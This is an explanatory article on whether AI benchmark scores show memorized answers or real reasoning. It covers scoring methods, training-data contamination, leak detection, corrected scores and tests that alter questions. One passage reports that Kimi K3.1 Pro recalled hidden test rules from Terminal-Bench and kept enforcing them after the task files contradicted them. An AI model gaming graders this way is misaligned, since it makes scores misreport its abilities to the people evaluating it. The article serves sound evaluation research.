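# Whether AI benchmarks measure recall of answers or detection of flawed reasoning

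## What a benchmark score records and what it leaves out

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models under the same conditions to compare the results. In most of the benchmarks that developers quote when they release a language model, each item has a question and one answer that the benchmark's makers count as correct. These answers form the answer key. A model's score, usually called its accuracy, is the share of items on which its final answer matches the key. A leaderboard ranks models by this score.

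Accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but it doesn't distinguish answers a model worked out from answers it reproduced from its training text. It also indicates almost nothing about whether the model would notice a faulty question, a broken argument or its own mistake, since benchmark makers try hard to keep faulty questions out.

### From one question to a rank

MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects. In one question from its logical fallacies section, the test-taker must name the fallacy in which someone argues that a lack of evidence proves something. The options are appeal to ignorance, double negative, equivocation and burden of proof, and the answer key lists option A, appeal to ignorance.

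A testing program sends the model the question and the four options. The model writes a reply, which may be one letter or a page of argument ending in a letter. A text-matching rule then picks out the letter, the program compares it with the key, and the item scores 1 or 0. Nothing the model wrote before the letter affects the score. Random guessing would score about 25%.

Questions without answer options need a more flexible comparison. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts, and about three quarters of them require a written answer. For the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a second language model, called a model judge, extracts the final answer from each reply and decides whether it agrees with the stored one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, uses a similar method and allows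 a small tolerance on numbers. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, doesn't need a judge because the model submits a short program that returns the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* instructs the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation earns no points.

Scale Labs then averages the marks into a score and puts a 95% confidence interval around it. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. In late 2026 the top model scores 54.80%, plus or minus 1.94 points. The next five score from 46.50% down to 44.32%, and their intervals overlap, so they share second place. These margins are about what sampling alone would produce with 2,500 right-or-wrong marks. They reflect chance in which questions were included and don't show how the model reached any answer.

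Some leaderboards then combine several tests into one score. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* is a weighted average of nine. HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of HLE, has a weight of 10%, so each question counts for 0.01 points out of 100. Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that Anthropic model an index of 65, first among 74 models, against a median of 40. Readers can't tell from this number which questions a model got right, or why.

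### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses the fallacy item to illustrate memorization, the weakest of three ways a model can reach a correct answer. Memorization means reproducing a sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) almost exactly as it appeared in the training text. It typically works only when the wording has changed little. The paper argues that someone who had never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could not normally derive it from the question. This is a little too strong for a multiple-choice test, where the similarity in meaning between "lack of evidence" and "ignorance" is a decent hint.

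Using a hint of that sort counts as what they call comprehension. The term is generous, because it means answering from learned associations that still work when the question is paraphrased but involve no chain of steps. Their example is a question about Sammy, who wanted to go to where the people were. The right option is "populated areas", and the link between "people" and "populated" is enough to find it.

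They describe reasoning as a search. The solver starts from the question x, reaches a first intermediate state s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, and stops at the first step k at which a test H(x, sₖ) shows that the goal has been reached. The results of earlier steps determine both what the solver does next and when it stops, so following a fixed sequence of five steps does not count as reasoning. Their example comes from LogiQA, a set of logic questions. In it, a report finds that a special programme for children aged three to five improved their chances at school, and concludes that a similar programme would help all children. The solver has to find the gap in the argument. The answer marked correct is that the investigators had unknowingly included a large group of children with other, earlier schooling.

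The three definitions are useful, but Nwadike and colleagues sorted their example items by reading them, without testing how any model answers them. A LogiQA item tests memory if the model has already seen it with its answer, as their discussion of training data implies. ReClor, a set of reading questions about arguments, appears both among their examples of comprehension and in their list of benchmarks that require reasoning. Whether an answer came from memory or from a search depends on the model's history with the item, so it can't be determined from the benchmark's name.

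Two broader terms, recall and reasoning, are usually enough to interpret a score. Recall means producing an answer because that answer, or a near copy of the question, was in the training data. Reasoning means deriving the answer from what the question states, in steps that would still work if the details changed. Error detection is different from both and means noticing that a question, an argument or an answer is wrong, and saying where. The fallacy item is about an error in reasoning, yet a model can name the appeal to ignorance from memory and still accept a report that calls a drug harmless because nobody has complained about it.

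### A right answer from a broken argument

Suppose an item asks for 16/64 in lowest terms. One solver divides the top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. Another strikes out the 6 because it appears in both numbers, and also gets 1/4. Both answers match the key, but the second method is invalid. Applied to 15/54, it gives 1/4 again, when the correct answer is 5/18.

Crossing the answer with the reasoning gives four combinations:

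| | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Divides both numbers by 16, answers 1/4. Mark: 1 | Strikes out the 6s, answers 1/4. Mark: 1 |
| Wrong answer | Divides both numbers by 16, finds 1/4, then gives the letter of a different option. Mark: 0 | Subtracts 15 from both numbers, answers 1/49. Mark: 0 |

A marker who has only the answer key can check whether an answer matches it, but not whether the reasoning was sound. Accuracy counts correct answers regardless of the reasoning behind them, so a model that scores 90% may have reasoned soundly on all of those items, half of them, or none. Valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, but a model that reasons soundly can still be marked wrong if it misreports its answer or if the key is wrong.

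Someone has to check the steps to separate the columns. Nwadike and colleagues rank final answers alone as the weakest evidence for reasoning, a published but unchecked chain of steps as stronger, and a checked chain as stronger still. They propose two measures for checked chains. The step validity rate is the average share of steps that pass a check, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step passes. The digit-striking solution has an accuracy of 100%, but if it has two steps, striking out the 6s and reading off what remains, it scores one half on the first measure and zero on the second.

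Even a fully valid chain of steps may not show how a model reached its answer, because the model may recall 1/4 first and write out the division afterwards. Nwadike and colleagues therefore separate validity (the steps are sound) from faithfulness (the model relied on the steps). They suggest testing faithfulness by changing an intermediate number that ought to matter and checking whether the final answer changes too. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't rely on the written steps.

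### Other things the mark does not capture

Contamination is any presence of benchmark material in a model's training data. It can raise the model's score without improving its ability, and readers can't detect it from the score alone.

A false premise is an untrue assumption in a question. "Why does a lack of evidence prove a claim false?" contains one. A model trained and ranked on items that always have a correct answer is never given such a question, so it gets no marks for objecting to one.

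A model abstains when it declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". On FrontierMath, abstaining and answering wrongly both earn zero, so a model loses no points by guessing.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If it is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 of them will be correct. Scale Labs asks models for their confidence and reports a calibration error beside each accuracy figure, but ranks them by accuracy. The top entry has a calibration error of 39, where zero would be perfect.

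Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A mathematics exam has low construct validity if pupils can pass by memorizing last year's answers. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop on this problem, where participants stood in different parts of a room to show how far they agreed with provocative claims about AI. They ended up scattered, with almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system or whether it is a real property of one. Benchmark makers who claim to measure reasoning are therefore claiming to measure something that specialists have not agreed how to define.

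### Where the scores stand in late 2026

How models reach their right answers matters because they do well on these tests. They passed 90% on MMLU some time ago. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) give this as their reason for building Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Every model measured when that test was first published scored below 10%. Scale Labs' top entry now scores 54.8%, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 working with tools. The two figures come from different set-ups, so the gap between them does not measure progress.

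In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. This version of the benchmark has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, but the single score doesn't show how the model did on each type. A model could score 68% by answering every knowledge question correctly and only 36% of the reasoning questions, or the other way round.

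The 43 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 are the benchmark's hardest, and the most difficult take a specialist several days. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. The score works out to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, meaning that too few problems remain unsolved to tell strong models apart.

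### Understanding or exposure

People who take such scores as a sign of understanding can point to tests that grade more than the final answer. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October. Thirty experts graded the full, anonymized solutions, with negative marks to discourage wrong answers. A system called ProofCouncil, built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and Astra on its own solved seven. Those referees would not have accepted digit-striking. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, so there was no answer key to remember. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems, and the other four systems scored nothing. Two is a small number, but neither result can be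 explained by a remembered answer or a broken argument. The drop from 98% to 3% doesn't show that the Tier 4 score was hollow, because Bloom chose these problems partly for their difficulty.

The opposing view is that high scores mostly reflect exposure to the material. In the narrow version, the model has seen the test items, and researchers have repeatedly found benchmark questions in training data. This is a concern for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for its development and has access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI checked for this with an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 but only 237 of the solutions. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI had held back. On Tier 4, where Epoch AI had held back some problems as well as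 solutions, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 48 problems in Tier 4 at the time, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate advantage from exposure.

Hidden questions are a good test of whether a model has memorized specific test items, but a poor test of whether it has seen thousands of questions of the same kind. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still need to reason through its next problem, while the second may need only something like muscle memory. A private set in the same style would not reveal this. The limit is clearest on a test of facts such as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, where 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions,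 with an average difference of 0.2 points. Those scores depend on exposure to the facts, as they should on a test of factual recall, and evidently not on memorized test items.

The two readings can both be right about one model, or about different items in one benchmark. Neither covers how models handle flawed questions, because most of this evidence concerns sound ones. The First Proof problems all had known solutions, so a system could safely assume that each question was sound. The Erdős problems come closer to testing error detection because a conjecture may be false, but the instructions ask for a proof or a disproof, so the system does not have to raise that possibility itself.

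## How remembered test answers get into scores

Developers train a language model in two stages, and benchmark material can enter at either stage. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant or an agent by training it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well.

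### Routes into the training data

The simplest route is through web text used for training. Most benchmarks are public files, so a developer who copies a large part of the web also copies some of them unless a filter catches them. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used a web search tool to look up 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question when the top five results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the correct answer word for word. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. This figure measures how much of MMLU a search can find, not how much was in any model's training data. The rates for single subjects are very noisy because each is based on only nine questions, so the 66.7% for philosophy means six questions.

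People also post benchmark questions on forums, blogs and teaching pages, often reworded and with a solution attached, and a filter for exact copies will miss many of these. Researchers sometimes build benchmarks from forum discussions that models have probably already read. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) took questions about Java projects from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and put them to two models from 2024. Some of the replies repeated the accepted answer almost word for word. On a ten-point scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 on questions posted before its training data ended and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Memorized answers are a plausible cause of the lower scores on later questions, but those questions also tend to concern later versions of the software, which the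 models knew less about.

A third route is to train on synthetic look-alikes, thousands of practice questions that a developer or a model can write in a benchmark's style without using the test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this benchmaxxing, a term it also applies to tuning a model to a benchmark's answer format or guessing what its grader rewards. A plainer name is training to the benchmark. The paper uses "benchleaking", or test-set leakage, only when the test items themselves enter the training data. Training to the benchmark typically produces a high score that drops on fresh or altered questions, whereas a model trained on leaked items can reproduce them exactly without seeing them in the prompt.

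If the model that writes the practice questions has memorized the test set, some of its "new" questions may be test items, and the developer may train on them without ever finding out.

Training environments are the fourth route. For reinforcement learning, developers set up tasks with automatic graders, and a task can come from a benchmark or closely resemble one. If the grader enforces a rule that the instructions leave out, attempts that happen to follow it receive higher rewards, so the model can learn the rule without reading the test file.

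### Signs of contamination

Outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so they have to infer contamination from what a model does. One older method uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ, the loss is

−(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)],

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A memorized text has a loss near zero. So does a text that is easy to predict for some other reason, such as a formulaic arithmetic problem, which is why Qin and colleagues warn that a low loss need not mean memorization. The method also needs the token probabilities, and many commercial services don't provide them.

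Another method gives the model the first half of a test question and checks whether it can write the rest. This needs only ordinary text output, but the model may be able to guess the second half from the first without having seen the question before. For example, a problem that begins with a farmer who owns 12 sheep and sells 5 will probably end with "How many are left?"

Masking has the same weakness. Reddy M and Karmakar tested six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on two masked versions of their 513 MMLU questions. In one, they hid a wrong option and told the model which option was right. In the other, they hid the longest word in the question. They flagged an item if the model restored at least half of the hidden option's words, or the exact missing word. On average, they flagged 72.5% of items. They compared this with chance rates of 5% or less and concluded that the models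 had memorized the vast majority of the questions.

Beating the chance rate for a missing word doesn't show that a model remembers the test, because that rate assumes a guess from the whole vocabulary, and any good reader can fill many such gaps from context. Restoring a missing wrong option exactly is better evidence, and the average rate for that was 14.2%. Even that figure will include easy cases. If the options are the four combinations of true and false for two statements, anyone can supply the missing one.

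The results for one of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, also look like a measurement fault. It restored none of the missing words exactly, while each of the other models restored at least half. In a related test, it scored 29.2% on four-option questions, little better than guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to a "distributed" kind of memory, but it seems more likely that a program misread or cut off the model's replies. For the related test, they reworded 100 questions so that each described its subject indirectly. Accuracy fell by 7.0 points when averaged over models but by 11.5 when averaged over subjects, though the two figures should roughly agree. The audit is weak evidence about how much of MMLU any model remembers, though it is decent evidence that MMLU is widely available on the web.

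### Letting a base model run on

Qin and colleagues look for test items in the model's output that were not in its input at all, so the model is not given half the question first. Researchers usually test a base model by few-shot prompting, which means showing it several solved examples and then a new question in the same format. A testing program normally cuts the output off after the answer. Qin and colleagues switched off every stopping rule, so the model kept writing until it hit a length limit.

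After solving problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote problems 67 to 70 in order, with the benchmark's own solutions. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from problem 67. After a question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the same model wrote 15 more, and 14 of them matched test items in full. A base model continues the pattern in front of it, so one would expect it to write more questions and answers, but invented ones rather than the benchmark's.

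To count such cases, they compared everything the models wrote with the test set. An item counted as leaked only if the question, all its options or accompanying text, and the correct answer appeared together. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but did not accept paraphrases or equivalent answers. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the stored solution; a different working program did not count. They excluded the question under test and the solved examples.

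The experiment covered four base models and 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of items each model reproduced on HumanEval and on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school arithmetic problems, followed by two averages over all 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Developer | HumanEval reproduced | GSM8K reproduced | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Baidu | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
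| MiMo-V2.5-Base | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | Tencent | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE reproduced a misspelling, a stored solution and the order of the test set. This is about as close to proof of leakage as outsiders can get, because a model is very unlikely to produce all three by chance.

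### The Anti-Hack score

The last column is a corrected score. It treats every leaked item as wrong and keeps the number of items the same:

Anti-Hack score = (items answered correctly and not leaked) ÷ (all items).

ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems on the ordinary test. It had reproduced 158 of them, so only six still count, and its score falls from 100% to 3.66%. The same calculation lowers its scores on OpenBookQA from 98.60 to 14.20, on GSM8K from 91.21 to 17.21, and on GPQA-Main, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, from 59.15 to 32.81. These four benchmarks account for about 14 of the 16.6 points that ERNIE's average loses, and it drops from first to last among the four models.

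The Anti-Hack correction subtracts too much, because a model might have solved a leaked item anyway. Based on the published percentages, ERNIE answered about 92% of the reproduced GSM8K items correctly and about 86% of the others. If the two groups are equally hard, an uncontaminated ERNIE would have scored in the mid-80s, close to DeepSeek's 84.15 and far above the corrected score of 17. The leak seems to have helped more on GPQA-Main, where ERNIE got 118 of the 155 reproduced items right (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). DeepSeek, with no detected leaks on this benchmark, scored 50.89. So the leak probably added about nine points to ERNIE's score, while the Anti-Hack correction removes 26.

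These estimates assume that ERNIE did not also remember the items it failed to reproduce. It may well have, in which case the correction takes away too little. Exact matching cannot detect training on paraphrased test items. The strict rule, which requires both the question and the solution to match, misses even obvious cases. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and its own stored solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% together with the HumanEval+ solution. Its Anti-Hack score is therefore 78.66 on HumanEval+ but only 3.66 on HumanEval. When Qin and colleagues required only the question to match, ERNIE's average fell further, to 60.93, and DeepSeek's to 74.45.

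The limit on output length also affects how much leakage is counted. The models could write up to 4,096 tokens after a GPQA question but only 256 after an MMLU question, which leaves room for perhaps two or three more questions. ERNIE's leakage rate of 6.9% on MMLU might be higher with a longer limit. The paper acknowledges that a rate of zero doesn't show that the training data were clean.

Because the Anti-Hack score has errors in both directions, it is better for flagging suspect scores than for estimating ability. A drop of 16.6 points is a good reason to distrust a published score, but it isn't enough to work out what the score should have been.

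### Models that barely depend on leaked items

The same table is also the best evidence against treating every high score as memory. DeepSeek's average falls by 1.5 points and Hy3's by 1.3, and both still score above 76. Even these losses overstate the effect of memory, because more than a third of each comes from WinoGrande, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one word and have opposite answers. One sentence says that Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always got the easier cases; the other replaces "easier" with "harder". A model that sees one sentence can write the other without having read it before. All four models were counted as reproducing between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande. Qin and colleagues say in an appendix that these matches are not evidence of leakage, but they still subtract them from the scores.

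Leakage also varies between test sets for the same model, so a model that has seen one hasn't necessarily seen the rest. MiMo reproduced nearly three quarters of HumanEval but 0.5% of MMLU and nothing from GPQA-Main, and about 3.7 of the 5 points it loses come from HumanEval.

None of this applies directly to the strongest commercial models, because their developers don't release the base models and outsiders can't switch off the stopping rules. The evidence for these models comes from indirect comparisons, such as Epoch AI's on FrontierMath, which found no significant advantage on problems that OpenAI had access to.

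### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1

The clearest sign so far of recall in a post-trained model involves grading rules. In the benchmark Terminal-Bench, an agent carries out tasks on a computer's command line, and a program then checks the result with tests the agent cannot see while it works. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research published *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. As Qin and colleagues summarize it, in 23.3% of its attempts the model wrote rules that exist only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, which its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the task files were changed to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept applying the old one.

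Qin and colleagues repeated the first part on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. While solving the tasks, K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule on 9 of 63, and K3 on 1. They then wrote the opening of each model's reasoning so that the model went on to list the instructions it had received. With this opening, K3.1 Pro listed at least one hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on 6.

In one task the agent has to harmonize a melody in four parts in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions mention no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give conventional ranges for the four voices, so this example could be an informed guess. The six tasks counted for K3 suggest that such guesses happen, or that the model judge used for the count sometimes reports a hidden rule where there isn't one. But guessing doesn't explain why the newer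 model lists hidden rules more than five times as often. It is an even weaker explanation for the results with altered task files, because a model relying on a sensible default should drop it when the instructions say otherwise.

Comparing the two models also suggests where the rules came from. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot describes much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. If both models were built from the same base, the rules most likely came in during post-training. Training environments are an obvious possible source, but this is an inference, and the model could also have read the rules in documents that Moonshot added at that stage.

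Qin and colleagues also report that K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek model each lose more than 13 points on MaxxBench, a set of altered coding tasks. They conclude that leakage is accelerating. Their evidence for a trend is weak because, although K3 and K3.1 Pro allow a before-and-after comparison, the four base models cover only one point in time.

### Familiar questions in medicine

A model that knows a test item may still have reached the right answer some other way. In *From Small to Large*, a study of medical exams, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tried to connect knowledge of the items to right answers. They gave twelve models only the answer options of 2,576 questions and told them to write the question that belonged to each set. A model judge decided whether each written question tested the same thing as the original. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and the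 weakest on 9.3%.

They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could reconstruct with its accuracy on the rest. In the ordinary multiple-choice test, the averages were 88.4% and 81.0%, a gap of 7.4 points. When the models had to answer without seeing the options, the averages fell to 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points. The odds of a right answer are about 1.8 times as high for reconstructable questions in both settings, so the wider gap doesn't show that memory matters twice as much without the options. The multiple-choice gap looks smaller in percentage points because those scores are already close to 100%.

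A more basic doubt is that easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. Given the options scurvy, rickets, beriberi and pellagra, anyone with textbook knowledge can guess that the question is about a vitamin deficiency, and can probably answer it too. In their main text, Nananukul and Kejriwal admit that difficulty is a plausible confounder, but they still describe the gap as a memorization effect.

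Their supplementary analysis suggests that difficulty is the explanation. It compares different models on the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. If memory were producing right answers, the models that could reconstruct a question should have been more likely to answer it correctly. They were at most very slightly more likely to do so. The odds ratio was 1.07, where 1 means no link, and the difference from 1 was well within chance (p = 0.43).

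Two further checks found little sign of remembered text. In the first, Claude Opus 5.5, run twice as an independent rater, read 120 of the successful reconstructions. Both runs rated 107 as inferable from the options and standard textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail of the original in any reconstruction. This check could easily miss memories, because the instructions had told the models to write a minimal question without invented patient details. The second check, a refined form of half-question completion, gave each model the first half of 180 questions, once with the dataset's name and once without. The name should help if a model has stored the text under it. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the overlap with the true second half was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it.

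So the 7.4 and 14.5 points are poor estimates of how much memory adds to a medical score. They mostly reflect the difference between guessable questions and less guessable ones. In the study, most right answers were on questions the model could not reconstruct. These made up between 55.9% and 71.0% of all questions, depending on the model. Nananukul and Kejriwal take this to mean that familiarity contributes only slightly. They may be right, but a model could remember the diagnosis for a particular case and still be unable to write out the case from the four answer options.

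## Changing the question to separate recall from reasoning

The familiar questions in the medical study may have been easier than the others. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing a question with an altered version of itself. They change the question in a controlled way, so that a remembered answer no longer helps or so that only irrelevant details differ. A model that works out its answers should score about the same on both versions, while one that remembers them should score lower on the altered version.

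Changing a question can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to memory, and one common kind of change barely tests memory.

### Four kinds of change

The first test problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. Someone who suspects that a model has memorized this problem could change it in four ways.

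| Change | Example | Right answer | Does a remembered "$18" still score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Omar's ducks lay 21 eggs | $28 | No |
| Irrelevant text | Two of the ducks are a year older than the others | $18 | Yes |
| New requirement | Janet sells eggs only in full boxes of six | $12 | No |
| Wholly new problem | A question about train tickets | Depends on the question | No |

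Adding irrelevant text differs from the other changes because it leaves the right answer the same. A model that had memorized the problem could therefore ignore the ducks' ages and still answer correctly. The added sentence tests whether a model gets distracted, and if memorization had any effect, it would help keep the score from falling.

For the other changes, the size of the drop depends on ability as well as memory. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share r of the items and can work out a share s of all items, remembered or not. It scores r + (1 − r)s on the originals and s on altered versions where memory is useless, so it drops by r(1 − s). A model that remembers 40% of the answers and can work out half of the items falls from 70% to 50%. If it can work out 95% of them, it falls only from 97% to 95%. A steady score therefore suggests that a strong model doesn't need remembered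 answers, but doesn't prove that it has none. A model that gives the remembered answer even after the numbers have changed will drop further, by r, and its wrong answers on those items will match the old key.

A score can also drop for reasons other than memorization. New numbers may make the arithmetic harder, a new requirement adds a step, and a careless rewrite can leave two defensible answers. Researchers can check for these causes by giving both versions of the question to people, or by testing a model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. That model can't have memorized the originals, so any points it loses on the changed questions must have another cause.

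### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2024 with GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Adding one irrelevant clause each to the problems lowered performance by up to 65%. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on the new set than on the original, but the strongest models of the time hardly did. Both results are dated, and the 65% in particular is weak evidence about current models.

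Later models still lose points when the names and numbers change, but the losses are smaller. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the template method to longer texts and newer models. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and prepared 12 questions on each. An AI agent drafted the questions and answers, and human annotators had to correct almost half of them. The researchers then generated ten versions of each article, replacing the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Hand-written rules kept the new texts coherent. For example, if an article divides fourteen casualties into nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up.

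All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the text, they lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. On the arithmetic questions, which are the closest to GSM-Symbolic, six of the nine models lost a statistically significant 4.7 to 7.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine, scored 95.67% on the full set of real questions and 92.30% on the invented ones. Its score fell only slightly, but its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

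Tighidet and colleagues examined the models' wrong answers to see whether the models were repeating remembered facts instead of reasoning. A model that did this would, for example, read about an invented space program and give a date from the real one. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers on reasoning questions matched the real fact. The researchers conclude that direct recall is not the main way recent models fail.

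This is good evidence about the errors, but it doesn't show how the models got the original questions right. A model needs a cue to recall something, and text that replaces the Apollo program with an invented program and crew would contain few cues for the real dates. Memory could therefore have supplied or confirmed many right answers on the real articles without causing any wrong answers on the invented versions.

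The pattern of losses fits that explanation fairly well. Some questions required no reasoning, only finding an answer stated in the text. When those answers changed, all nine models lost points on these questions too, by 1.9 to 9.3 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost 7.0 points on both these questions and the reasoning questions. But when the answer stayed the same, most models lost little on either type. The losses are concentrated on questions whose real answer a model could have known in advance. An alternative explanation is that answers that stay the same when names change are easier to guess, as a yes or no would be.

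Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers, leaving the rest as real cues. Accuracy fell as the invented share rose to about half, then partly recovered as it rose further. A half-real article seems harder than a wholly invented one, probably because the remembered facts conflict with the text.

### Irrelevant text in economics problems

The most thorough experiment with irrelevant text is in *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026). It uses 60 private graduate-level microeconomics problems, typically a little over 200 words long, each with one verified answer. For each problem, Akimitsu wrote an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but changes neither the answer nor the method.

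Each problem has four versions. It comes with or without the passage, and the prompt either ends there or adds "Provide a complete explanation." Thirty-eight models answered every version five times. Of the 45,600 planned answers, 45,402 received a mark. A model judge, Grok 4.3, marked most of them. A second judge checked 2,750 of the marks and agreed with 97.6% of them.

| | No explanation requested | Explanation requested |
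|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 55.2% right | 62.2% right |
| With the passage | 43.6% right | 49.1% right |

To estimate the effect of each change, Akimitsu fits the equation

y = β₁d + β₂e + β₃(d × e) + γ + α + ε.

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is 1 if the passage is present, and e is 1 if the prompt asks for an explanation. γ and α account for each model's ability and each problem's difficulty, and ε is the remaining variation. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 18 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 6.2 points. The interaction β₃ was indistinguishable from zero, so explaining the answer didn't measurably help models ignore the passage.

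The models answered 58.7% of the clean versions correctly and got about a fifth fewer right with the passage. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. Qwen3.7 Max, the most accurate model, was among the least affected, so the average drop is a poor guide to the strongest models.

With the passage added, the share of the models' answers with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share in which the final answer followed from the written reasoning hardly changed, going from 85.9% to 84.6%. Most of the extra failures were therefore coherent solutions that contained an early error, and a reader who only checked whether the answer fitted the explanation would miss them.

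#### Models that reason by default

Akimitsu sorted the models by whether they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, without being told to. One might expect the models that do to notice that the passage is irrelevant.

| Type of model | Models | Without the passage | With the passage | Loss in points | Loss as a share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
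| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The differences in points lost are well within chance (p = 0.67), and Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. That looks too strong given the last column, where the models without a reasoning mode lost nearly twice as much, as a share of what they could lose, as those that reason by default. But only five models lack a reasoning mode, and they differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning. It is safer to conclude that reasoning by default did not prevent the losses and may have reduced them slightly.

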